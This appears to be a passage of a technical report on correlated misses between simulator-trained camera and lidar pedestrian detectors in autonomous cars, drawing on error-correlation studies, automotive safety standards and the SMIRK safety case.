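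The most informative check therefore compares each simulator's output with real measurements. The manufacturer could brake a real car on several surfaces, record the stopping distances and repeat every stop in both simulators. If both predict too short a distance on wet leaves, they share that fault whether or not they have a common origin, and it will remain whether their data is pooled or kept separate. The same comparison works for the number of lidar points on a dark coat at 40 metres, or the width of a walking person's outline.

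## Measuring shared failures and weighing them against the gain

Checking simulators against real measurements shows which faults the simulators share, but not which people both detectors miss. To find that out, the manufacturer has to run both detectors on the same real encounters and count the people both miss. Detectors never trained on synthetic data also share many errors, so their shared errors are the baseline for any comparison.

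### Shared errors without a simulator

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small image classifiers and measured how often both were wrong about the same image. They used handwritten letters from the EMNIST dataset and small photographs of animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10. The two networks in a pair trained on the same images or on separate sets. They shared an architecture or one had an extra layer, and they used the same method or different methods to set their initial weights.

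Changing the architecture or the initial weights barely changed the error correlation. Using separate training images lowered it only slightly. The last column of the table comes from putting the measured averages into the joint-failure formula.

| Images | What the two networks shared | Average error | Error correlation | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Data, architecture and initial-weight method | 8.8% | 0.71 | 6.5% |
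| Letters | None of these | 10.4% | 0.58 | 6.5% |
| Photographs | Data, architecture and initial-weight method | 27.7% | 0.73 | 22.3% |
| Photographs | None of these | 33.7% | 0.65 | 25.9% |

The networks with separate data were also less accurate, although the paper states that every network trained on half of the images. It doesn't explain the difference. For letters, the lower correlation and the higher error rate cancelled out. For photographs, the networks with separate data had the lower correlation but were wrong together more often.

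Part of the correlation arises because some images are hard for any network. The correlation between networks that shared nothing was only about 0.25 on the eighth of images where they were least certain, but close to 1 on the images where they were most confident. The networks made few errors when they were most confident, but nearly all of those errors were shared. A car could slow down when its detectors are unsure, but this would not help with errors they make confidently.

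Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to make networks independent by penalising each one during training for leaning towards its partner's wrong answers. A strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3 but cut average accuracy from 91% to 72%. A mild penalty left the correlation at about 0.5 and improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point.

Different views of the same object helped more. When five networks each received a 3D handwritten digit from a different angle, the average correlation fell to about 0.25. Individually, the networks misclassified about 18% to 30% of the digits. If their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong on about 0.1% of the digits, but they were all wrong on about 3%.

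### A real camera and a real lidar

Five views of a digit are a poor substitute for different sensors. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on real nuScenes recordings. For each of 187,544 labelled objects, they recorded whether both detectors, only one, or neither found it. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from their counts.

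| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both, if independent | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |
| Pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 29.4% | 0.31 |
| Within 10 metres | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| Beyond 50 metres | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |

Distance accounts for some of the overall correlation, since a distant object is small in the image and returns few lidar points. Within 10 metres the correlation is much lower, but the detectors still miss nearly twice as many objects together as independent detectors would.

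These miss rates overstate the danger. They include distant and mostly hidden objects, and a detection counts only if its box overlaps the true box enough when viewed from above. For a person 0.7 metres across, placing the box 0.4 metres too far away counts as a miss, although the car would still brake. Both detectors were trained on nuScenes recordings, so the correlation reflects physical difficulty as well as gaps in their shared real data. Cao and colleagues didn't separate the results by lighting or weather, so the figures don't show how the pair performs at night.

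Architecture may matter more than Gottschalk and colleagues' results suggest, because their two designs differed by only one layer. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, compared entirely different kinds of model on CIFAR-10. The errors of two convolutional networks correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of other kinds of model, such as those built from decision trees. The test used only 2,000 training images and 500 test images, and it used a different measure of correlation.

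*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two language models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on one dataset, and that more accurate models agreed more often in their errors. If detectors behave similarly, improving both channels could make their remaining misses more alike.

Even a modest correlation between models' errors can remove much of the benefit of combining them. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) had 13 vision-language models judge from recordings whether a robot had completed its task. The two best models both misjudged 27% of the attempts that at least one of them misjudged, compared with about 14% if their errors had been independent. A majority vote of the best three scored 0.78 in balanced accuracy, against 0.76 for the best model alone. Three models of that quality with independent errors would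 have reached roughly 0.82.

### The cost of proving a low correlation

A correlation of 0.3 is easy to measure, but proving one as small as a channel's failure probability, p, takes about as much data as testing the whole car. If the true correlation is zero, an estimate from N encounters has a standard error of about 1/√N. Gottschalk and colleagues' argument then requires, at 95% confidence,

1.64/√N ≤ p, or N ≥ 2.7/p².

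The alternative is to test the whole car and observe no joint failures. If the true joint failure probability were p², the chance of seeing none in N encounters would be about e^(−N·p²), which falls below 5% when N reaches 3/p². The two requirements are nearly equal because both tests depend on the same rare event. With independent channels and p = 0.0001, 300 million encounters would contain about three joint failures, and a much smaller sample would probably contain none.

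In Gottschalk and colleagues' most favourable estimate, showing directly that a car's perception is safer than a human driver takes 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Two independent channels would reduce this to about 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 between the channels would raise it to about 37 billion.

Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) are more optimistic. In *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, they conclude that road tests can demonstrate the reliability of redundant sensors whose errors are only weakly dependent. The two papers are compatible, but a manufacturer relying on this result still needs evidence that the dependence is weak. Berk and colleagues also warn that low sun or a burst of rain can cause errors in many consecutive measurements. A thousand frames from one encounter are therefore much weaker evidence than a thousand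 encounters.

Finding out whether a shared simulator causes more joint failures takes far less data, at least for rare situations in which each detector still misses 5% or 20% of people.

### An experiment that isolates the simulator

The experiment needs two simulators, A and B, and four networks. Researchers train one camera network and one lidar network in A, and another of each in B. All four networks also train on the same real drives. The architectures, the number of simulated scenes and the list of situations stay the same. They then run all four networks on the same real encounters and count the joint misses of each of the four camera-lidar pairs, two of which share a simulator.

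Let C_A be 1 if the camera network trained in A misses a person and 0 if it detects them, and define C_B, L_A and L_B in the same way, with L for lidar. The average increase in joint failures from sharing a simulator is

D = ½·E[C_A·L_A + C_B·L_B − C_A·L_B − C_B·L_A] = ½·E[(C_A − C_B)·(L_A − L_B)].

Because of the product on the right, an encounter affects D only if switching simulators changes the result for both sensors. It raises D if both networks from one simulator miss the person and both from the other detect them. It lowers D if the two networks that miss are the camera network from one simulator and the lidar network from the other. If 60 of 2,000 encounters raise D and 10 lower it, D is 1.25 percentage points.

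D can be positive without shared faults if one simulator is better for both sensors. Suppose networks trained in A miss 10% of people, networks trained in B miss 20%, and all misses are independent. The pairs that share a simulator then miss 1% and 4%, the mixed pairs miss 2% each, and D is 0.5 percentage points. The researchers can subtract this part of D, which is half the product of the two sensors' differences in miss rate. They should also train several copies of each network, since chance differences in training affect which people a network misses.

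Adding a pair trained only on real data would show how much the synthetic data helps, and adding a pair trained on data from both simulators would show whether pooling that data works better than keeping it separate.

Running every network on the same recordings keeps other common causes equal, including the software and calibration faults described in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*. Some shared misses aren't caused by simulation. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), a radar and a lidar can both miss a stationary object because their algorithms struggle to separate it from the background. If this happens regardless of which simulator the networks trained in, it raises every pair's joint misses and leaves D unchanged. A fault present in both simulators has the same effect, so a D of zero doesn't prove the synthetic data is harmless.

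Human labellers should label the test recordings without help from the detectors. If they only correct boxes that a network proposes, they may never box the people whom every network misses, and the experiment has to count those joint failures.

A literature search found no study that ran this experiment. The closest, *How much real data do we actually need* (2019), trained a detector on several simulated datasets, separately and together, and then fine-tuned it on 1,500 real images. Combining the datasets gave better results on all but one of the real test sets. But the study scored each detector by itself, so it doesn't show whether two detectors trained on different datasets would miss different people. Cao and colleagues' method already counts shared failures, so the main work left is training the networks.

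### Tests inside the simulator

Counting joint misses in CARLA would be much cheaper, but the test scenes would have the same missing postures, rendering artifacts and class definitions as the training scenes. The test would therefore not reveal, for example, that a pedestrian detector had learned to ignore wheelchair users.

Real test data can reveal such faults. In *Towards Dense People Detection with Deep Learning and Depth images* (2020), a detector trained only on simulated depth images had an overall error above 24% on real ones. Testing in a second simulator, as MultiSim does, can also reveal faults, but only those that the two simulators don't share.

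Tests in CARLA are better suited to faults that arise after training. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2024) gave a simulated car up to three versions of the YOLOv5 object detector, all using the same camera images. To imitate memory errors or attacks, they corrupted some detectors by inserting random weights. With two or three detectors, the car used a detection only if at least two agreed.

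| Healthy detectors | Corrupted detectors | Runs with a collision, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| 0 | 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 or 7 |
| 0 | 3 | 8 |

The experiment shows that two healthy detectors can outvote a corrupted one. With one healthy and one corrupted detector, the car usually crashed, because the voting rule made it ignore whatever only the healthy detector found. A car that brakes if either detector finds something would have used those detections, but might also have braked for the corrupted detector's false ones.

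The evidence is limited even for this kind of fault. Wen and colleagues tested one short route, and zero collisions in 10 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26%.

More importantly for synthetic data, Wen and colleagues corrupted each detector separately, whereas a fault learned from shared training data could make all three miss the same person, and voting wouldn't correct the mistake. The healthy detectors were unmodified YOLOv5 models, so the experiment didn't test the effects of training in CARLA. It also didn't reveal any weakness the healthy detectors shared, since they never caused a collision.

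Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, did count shared errors, though also in CARLA. They compared every pair among seven camera detectors and calculated the average share of objects that both got wrong, including false detections. It ranged from 7.1% for FCOS and SSD to 15.8% for SSD and YOLOv5n. SSD is in both the pair with the fewest shared errors and the pair with the most, so choosing detectors with different designs doesn't ensure that they make different errors. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other datasets, so a manufacturer would need to repeat the comparison on real images before choosing a pair.

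Simulated tests can still be useful for comparing individual detectors. In *FailBench*, the 13 models ranked almost identically on simulated and real recordings, although the differences between them were smaller in simulation. These rankings reflect individual accuracy, and the overlap between two models' errors can differ between simulated and real recordings even when their ranks stay the same.

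### Break-even for a rare situation

Suppose each of the car's two detectors misses 20% of people lying on the road. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss 4%. The manufacturer then adds simulated scenes of people lying down, which cut each detector's miss rate to 5%. Let s be the share of each detector's remaining misses that come from a common fault, and assume that the rest are independent. The probability that both miss is then about

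0.05·s + (0.05·(1 − s))².

| Share of remaining misses from a common fault | Both miss | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 0 |
| Half | 2.6% | 0.49 |
| 80% | 4.0% | 0.79 |
| All | 5.0% | 1 |

The pair breaks even when about 80% of the remaining misses are shared. Above that share, the car fails to brake in more cases than before, although each detector misses only a quarter as many people. The squared term is small, so the break-even share is roughly the old joint failure probability divided by the new miss rate, here 4% divided by 5%.

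The result is very different if the detectors originally missed the same people, perhaps because neither had trained on anyone lying down. In that case, both missed the same 20% before the manufacturer added the scenes. Even if training on the synthetic data leaves them sharing every remaining miss, both now miss 5%, so the car fails to brake a quarter as often.

Two detectors can't jointly miss more people than the better one misses alone. If either detector's new miss rate is below the old joint miss rate, the pair has improved, however strongly their misses now correlate. In this example, synthetic data can make the pair worse only if fewer than 5% of people lying down were originally missed by both detectors. If each detector originally missed 20%, this means the correlation between their misses was below about 0.06.

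Cao and colleagues' results imply a correlation of 0.16 even for objects within 10 metres. With that correlation, the two original detectors would have missed the same 6.6% or so of people lying down, so cutting each detector's miss rate to 5% would help even if they shared all their remaining misses. This makes the harmful case seem only somewhat less likely, because the data covers ordinary objects and the correlation for people lying down could be quite different.

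The manufacturer should compare joint failure probabilities when deciding whether to use the synthetic data, because error correlation alone doesn't show whether the data helps. When half of the remaining misses are shared, the correlation rises from 0 to 0.49, but joint failures fall from 4% to 2.6%. When all misses are shared both before and after, the correlation stays at 1, but joint failures fall by three-quarters. In Gottschalk and colleagues' photograph experiment, the correlation fell and joint failures rose. Telling 2.6% from 4% reliably takes roughly 2,500 real encounters for each version of the pair, which the manufacturer could stage with dummies on a test track.

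The manufacturer could also give the simulated scenes to only one detector. If the camera network's miss rate falls to 5%, the lidar network's stays at 20% and their misses are independent, both networks will miss at once in 1% of cases. Training both on the scenes improves on that 1% only if less than about 17% of their remaining misses are shared. A manufacturer that expects more overlap may do better to train only one network on the scenes, even though the other will score worse on its own.

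The count also has to include ordinary encounters, because scenes added for a rare situation can change how the detectors respond to other people. Suppose 100 of every million encounters involve a person lying on the road, and the synthetic data cuts the number of these people whom both detectors miss from 20 to five. If an artifact in the same scenes makes both detectors miss 20 more people in the other 999,900 encounters, the car fails to brake in five more encounters per million. A test that includes only people lying down would show a large improvement. The manufacturer would need about 150,000 ordinary encounters to have a 95% chance of observing even one of the new misses.

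## What safety standards and safety cases ask of synthetic data

Before the manufacturer can sell the two-detector car, it has to persuade people outside the development team that the car is safe enough. It usually does this with a safety case, a written argument that divides a claim such as "the car brakes for pedestrians" into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. If both detectors were trained on CARLA scenes, the safety case has to address faults that affect both detectors and simulator errors that enter the product unnoticed. If the manufacturer also tests in CARLA, it has to show that the results match the car's behavior on the road. Separate rules cover these three problems, and solving one doesn't solve the others.

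### Dependent failure analysis

ISO 26262 is the main safety standard for electronic systems in cars. Part 9 lets a manufacturer split a strict safety requirement between two components and develop each to a less strict level, but only if the two are sufficiently independent. To show this, engineers carry out a dependent failure analysis, which includes the search for common causes mentioned earlier and a search for ways one failure could cause another. They then remove each cause or show that it is under control. The causes they have to consider include development faults as well as shared hardware and the environment.

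For the two-detector car, engineers would normally consider the power supply, the computer and the software that aligns the two sensors' data. CARLA isn't installed in the car, so a team working from a diagram of the car's parts could easily leave it out. The analysis should also cover what the channels shared during development, such as CARLA's 37 figures, its class definitions and the script that generates the scenes.

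A team could also leave out the simulator because ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, as *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) explains. A network that misses a person lying on the road because its training data contained nobody lying down is not malfunctioning. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards. Engineers applying it look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that make a working system behave dangerously. The manufacturer should check whether each condition defeats one channel or both.

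### Confidence in software tools

Part 8 of ISO 26262 covers the software tools that engineers use to develop a product, such as compilers. For each use of a tool, the engineers assess whether an error in the tool could introduce a fault into the product or hide one, and how confident they are of preventing or detecting that error. These two assessments determine the tool confidence level.

| Could a tool error affect safety? | Confidence in preventing or detecting it | Tool confidence level |
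|---|---|---|
| No | Any | 1 |
| Yes | High | 1 |
| Yes | Medium | 2 |
| Yes | Low | 3 |

Despite the name, a higher tool confidence level means the tool needs more scrutiny. At levels 2 and 3, the team has to qualify the tool, for example by testing it or documenting a record of successful use.

For example, CARLA's class list counts people in wheelchairs as riders, which can train both networks to ignore them. The answer in the first column is therefore yes, but the level also depends on the tests. If all the test scenes also come from CARLA, the tests will use the same class list and count those misses as correct, so the level is 3. If people label real recordings that include wheelchair users, the team will probably notice the misses and can argue for a lower level.

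ISO 26262 accepts past use as evidence only if the purpose and conditions were comparable, so CARLA's use in thousands of lane-keeping projects is poor evidence that its labels are suitable for detecting wheelchair users.

The tool confidence level also does not reflect how many channels an error reaches. An error in the camera's noise model and an error in the class list could both result in level 3, although only the error in the class list affects both networks. The manufacturer still needs the dependent failure analysis to distinguish them.

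Generative models are harder to assess in this way because they have no written rules to inspect. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers machine learning in cars, but its scope excludes specific guidelines for software tools that use AI. A manufacturer that trains on clips from Cosmos will have to develop much of its own method for showing that it would notice the generator's errors.

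### Credibility of virtual tests

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the EU's conditions for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. The European Commission amended it in March 2026. Under the 2022 text, a manufacturer may use simulation as evidence, but an authority can't approve a system on simulation alone. The manufacturer must show that its simulator is credible for the stated use.

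To do this, the manufacturer chooses measures, such as how often the system detects an object or when it starts to brake, and compares simulated results with real ones. It has to justify the difference it accepts and identify the settings that affect the results most. It also has to estimate how much uncertainty comes from the simulator's design, for example by comparing different modelling approaches, and a second simulator would be useful for this.

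A simulator can pass such a comparison for each channel and still misstate how often the channels fail together. Suppose the manufacturer has a dummy cross an unlit test track 100 times and repeats the encounters in CARLA. On the track, each detector misses the dummy 10 times, and eight of those misses coincide. In CARLA, each detector also misses it 10 times, but only one miss coincides. Each detector's miss rate in CARLA matches the track, but CARLA understates joint misses by a factor of eight. The regulation leaves the choice of measures largely to the manufacturer, so a manufacturer with redundant channels should include joint misses in the comparison.

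Further training in the same simulator can also make an earlier comparison unreliable. A network that trains on more CARLA scenes may improve in CARLA without improving on the road, and CARLA results will then overestimate its performance on the road. The regulation allows manufacturers to reuse results from earlier credibility assessments, but a manufacturer that has retrained a network on CARLA data should repeat the comparison.

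The regulation also sets a minimum list of physical tests, which an authority must conduct or witness. The list includes tests with a pedestrian standing still, crossing at 5 km/h and walking along the lane, but doesn't specify one with a person lying down. The authority can add scenarios, but if it doesn't add this one, two detectors that both miss people lying on the road could pass.

The United Nations' vehicle-regulation forum adopted a similar regulation on driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It was not yet in force in early December. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the participating countries on 30 July, giving them six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UNECE's *ADS* (2026),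 a proposal for a parallel global regulation, requires a safety case and a combination of virtual, track and road tests.

### Training data needs different rules

The EU's credibility rules apply to simulators that manufacturers use to validate a driving system. They set no requirements for simulated training data, and their criteria would often be wrong for it. Pedestrians covered in random checks are unrealistic, but training on them can still help a detector learn to ignore clothing. Conversely, a simulator may predict stopping distances accurately enough for an approval test even though all its pedestrians walk with the same stiff gait.

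Guidance on training data concentrates on the dataset. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) sets out a framework, based on ISO/PAS 8800, for collecting, labelling, selecting and maintaining data and for analysing the hazards that an inadequate dataset can cause. The manufacturer should analyse the camera and lidar datasets together. Otherwise, it may record the absence of people lying down as a separate gap in each dataset and miss that both gaps have the same cause.

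UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, requires evidence and reasoning for every safety claim, according to the National Academies. A manufacturer that claims its channels fail independently would therefore have to support that claim, and a shared simulator is an obvious reason to doubt it.

### The SMIRK safety case

SMIRK is a pedestrian braking system that Swedish companies and researchers built to publish a complete safety case for its machine-learning component. It runs in the commercial simulator Pro-SiVIC, and its design follows PeVi, the pedestrian-warning system from the two-simulator comparison described earlier. When the simulated radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. An anomaly detector then rejects images that differ too much from the training data. The car brakes only if the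 detection passes this check and satisfies a few simple rules.

The car brakes only when SMIRK's radar and camera both produce a detection, so a miss by either one prevents braking. The two sensors are therefore not redundant channels. This design reduces unnecessary braking, and the safety case contains no argument that one sensor would compensate for the other's misses.

The main claim is that the pedestrian-recognition component meets its safety requirements on a rural road in clear daylight, at speeds of up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The pedestrian must be upright, so the claim doesn't cover people sitting or lying on the road.

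Borg and colleagues support the claim with 34 documents and other items of evidence. They follow AMLAS, a University of York method for building machine-learning safety cases. All the images come from Pro-SiVIC, which simulated eight human figures in 616 scenarios each. The developers trained the network on three of the figures and tested it on two others. Engineers from a separate company then verified it on the last three, which were a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker.

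| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Miss rate within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |

The anomaly detector brought false detections below the limit, but it raised the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The construction worker accounted for about 92% of the extra misses, probably because his clothing looked unlike anything in the training data. The system missed him in more than 8% of his images within that range. That would exceed the 7% limit if the limit applied to each figure separately, but the average over all three figures met it.

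SMIRK did better in 25 complete braking tests, four of them with the construction worker. It always braked as soon as the radar reported a possible collision, but it still hit the pedestrian in two tests, which began with the pedestrian only 15 or 20 metres away.

The final verification was independent of the development team but used the same simulator. If all eight figures had unrealistically sharp outlines, for example, the network could rely on those outlines and still pass every test. Borg and colleagues also took their list of possible pedestrians from the simulator's catalogue instead of from traffic observations or accident statistics, so their completeness check could not reveal a kind of person missing from the catalogue.

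This is reasonable for SMIRK, because it operates only in the Pro-SiVIC simulator. Its safety case includes the claim that the test platform represents the platform on which the system will operate, and for SMIRK both are Pro-SiVIC. A manufacturer using the same argument for a real car would need real measurements to support that claim.

Borg and colleagues describe other limits and warn that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The simulated scenes contain only what a script puts there, so the network trained on very few kinds of object other than pedestrians. The researchers say that how to specify such examples in synthetic data is an open question. They also gave all pedestrians the same radar signature and all other test objects a single, simpler one, and they acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results.

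### An argument for two channels that share a simulator

The two-detector car needs a further argument that SMIRK's safety case doesn't contain. Its claim would be that, despite the shared simulator, both channels miss the same person no more often than the safety target allows. The manufacturer could support it in four steps:

1. List the simulator's known faults, using its documentation, bug reports and comparisons with real measurements. Results for each kind of person are also useful, as the misses of SMIRK's construction worker show.
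2. Identify which channels each fault reaches, and record what the team did about it.
3. Count joint misses in real encounters, separately for each situation that the synthetic data is meant to cover and for ordinary traffic.
4. State what the evidence can't exclude, with a number where possible.

For wheelchair users, the team would record in the first two steps that CARLA classes them as riders, that this error reaches both networks, and that the labels have been corrected. If the team then stages 600 real encounters with wheelchair users and at least one detector finds the person every time, the joint failure probability in encounters like these is below about 0.5% at 95% confidence. A target of 0.1% would require about 3,000 encounters without a joint miss. Neither test would cover people lying on the road, who need their own entry and their own encounters.

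The list should also include some faults that affect only one channel. For example, CARLA's simulated lidar doesn't account for a black coat, which at night could make both real sensors miss the person wearing it. The safety case therefore shouldn't use CARLA's joint miss rate for such encounters.

The third step is the most important, because it doesn't depend on the engineers' judgement about what the networks learned. A fault that reaches both datasets may cause few shared misses, and the break-even calculation may show that the pair has improved despite it. The first two steps are still necessary, because the team uses them to choose which encounters to stage.

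### Faults that nobody has listed

The main objection to this argument is that the first step can never be complete. Jakobi admitted that a simulation's arbitrary features are often hard to spot. The National Academies note that developers can design training data to break a misleading correlation if they anticipate it. The National Academies also conclude that some assumptions behind a learned component can't be checked before deployment, including the assumption that the training data varies in every way that matters.

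The objection is correct, but it also applies to detectors trained only on recordings, because recordings can contain misleading regularities that nobody has noticed. Engineers can find some of these faults by their effects. The National Academies recommend changing backgrounds or other irrelevant details in test images to see whether the output changes. If slightly blurring a person's outline makes the camera network miss them, the network may be relying on the sharp edges of rendered figures. The team can then add that fault to its list.

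Tests on real encounters can limit how common unlisted faults could be, because a miss by both detectors counts even if nobody can explain it. If an unlisted fault makes both detectors miss one person in 1,000, a test of 3,000 ordinary encounters has a 95% chance of including at least one such miss. If the fault affects one person in 100,000, the chance is only 3%. Real data can therefore rule out common faults but not very rare ones, and the safety case should include the fault rate below which the test is likely to miss a fault.

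A channel trained without synthetic data limits the harm from faults that the tests miss. Suppose an unlisted artifact makes both existing detectors miss one person in 100,000. The manufacturer adds a radar network trained only on recordings, and the car brakes if any of the three detects a person. If the radar network misses a tenth of those people, the artifact makes the car fail to brake for one person in a million. Adding the radar network also increases false alarms.

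The radar network must also be free of the simulator's indirect influence. The same artifact may still reach it if its labels come from a camera network trained in CARLA, or if its initial weights come from training on simulated data. The radar network also won't help detect people lying on the road if the recordings contain none, so the car will still depend on the two detectors trained on simulated scenes to detect them.

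Some very rare faults will appear only after the car is on sale. The European Commission requires manufacturers to notify authorities of safety-critical events without delay and to report every year on how the system performs in use. When a car hits a pedestrian, the manufacturer should run the recorded sensor data through each network separately. If both networks missed the person, the manufacturer should check whether their simulated training scenes share a fault that could explain the error.
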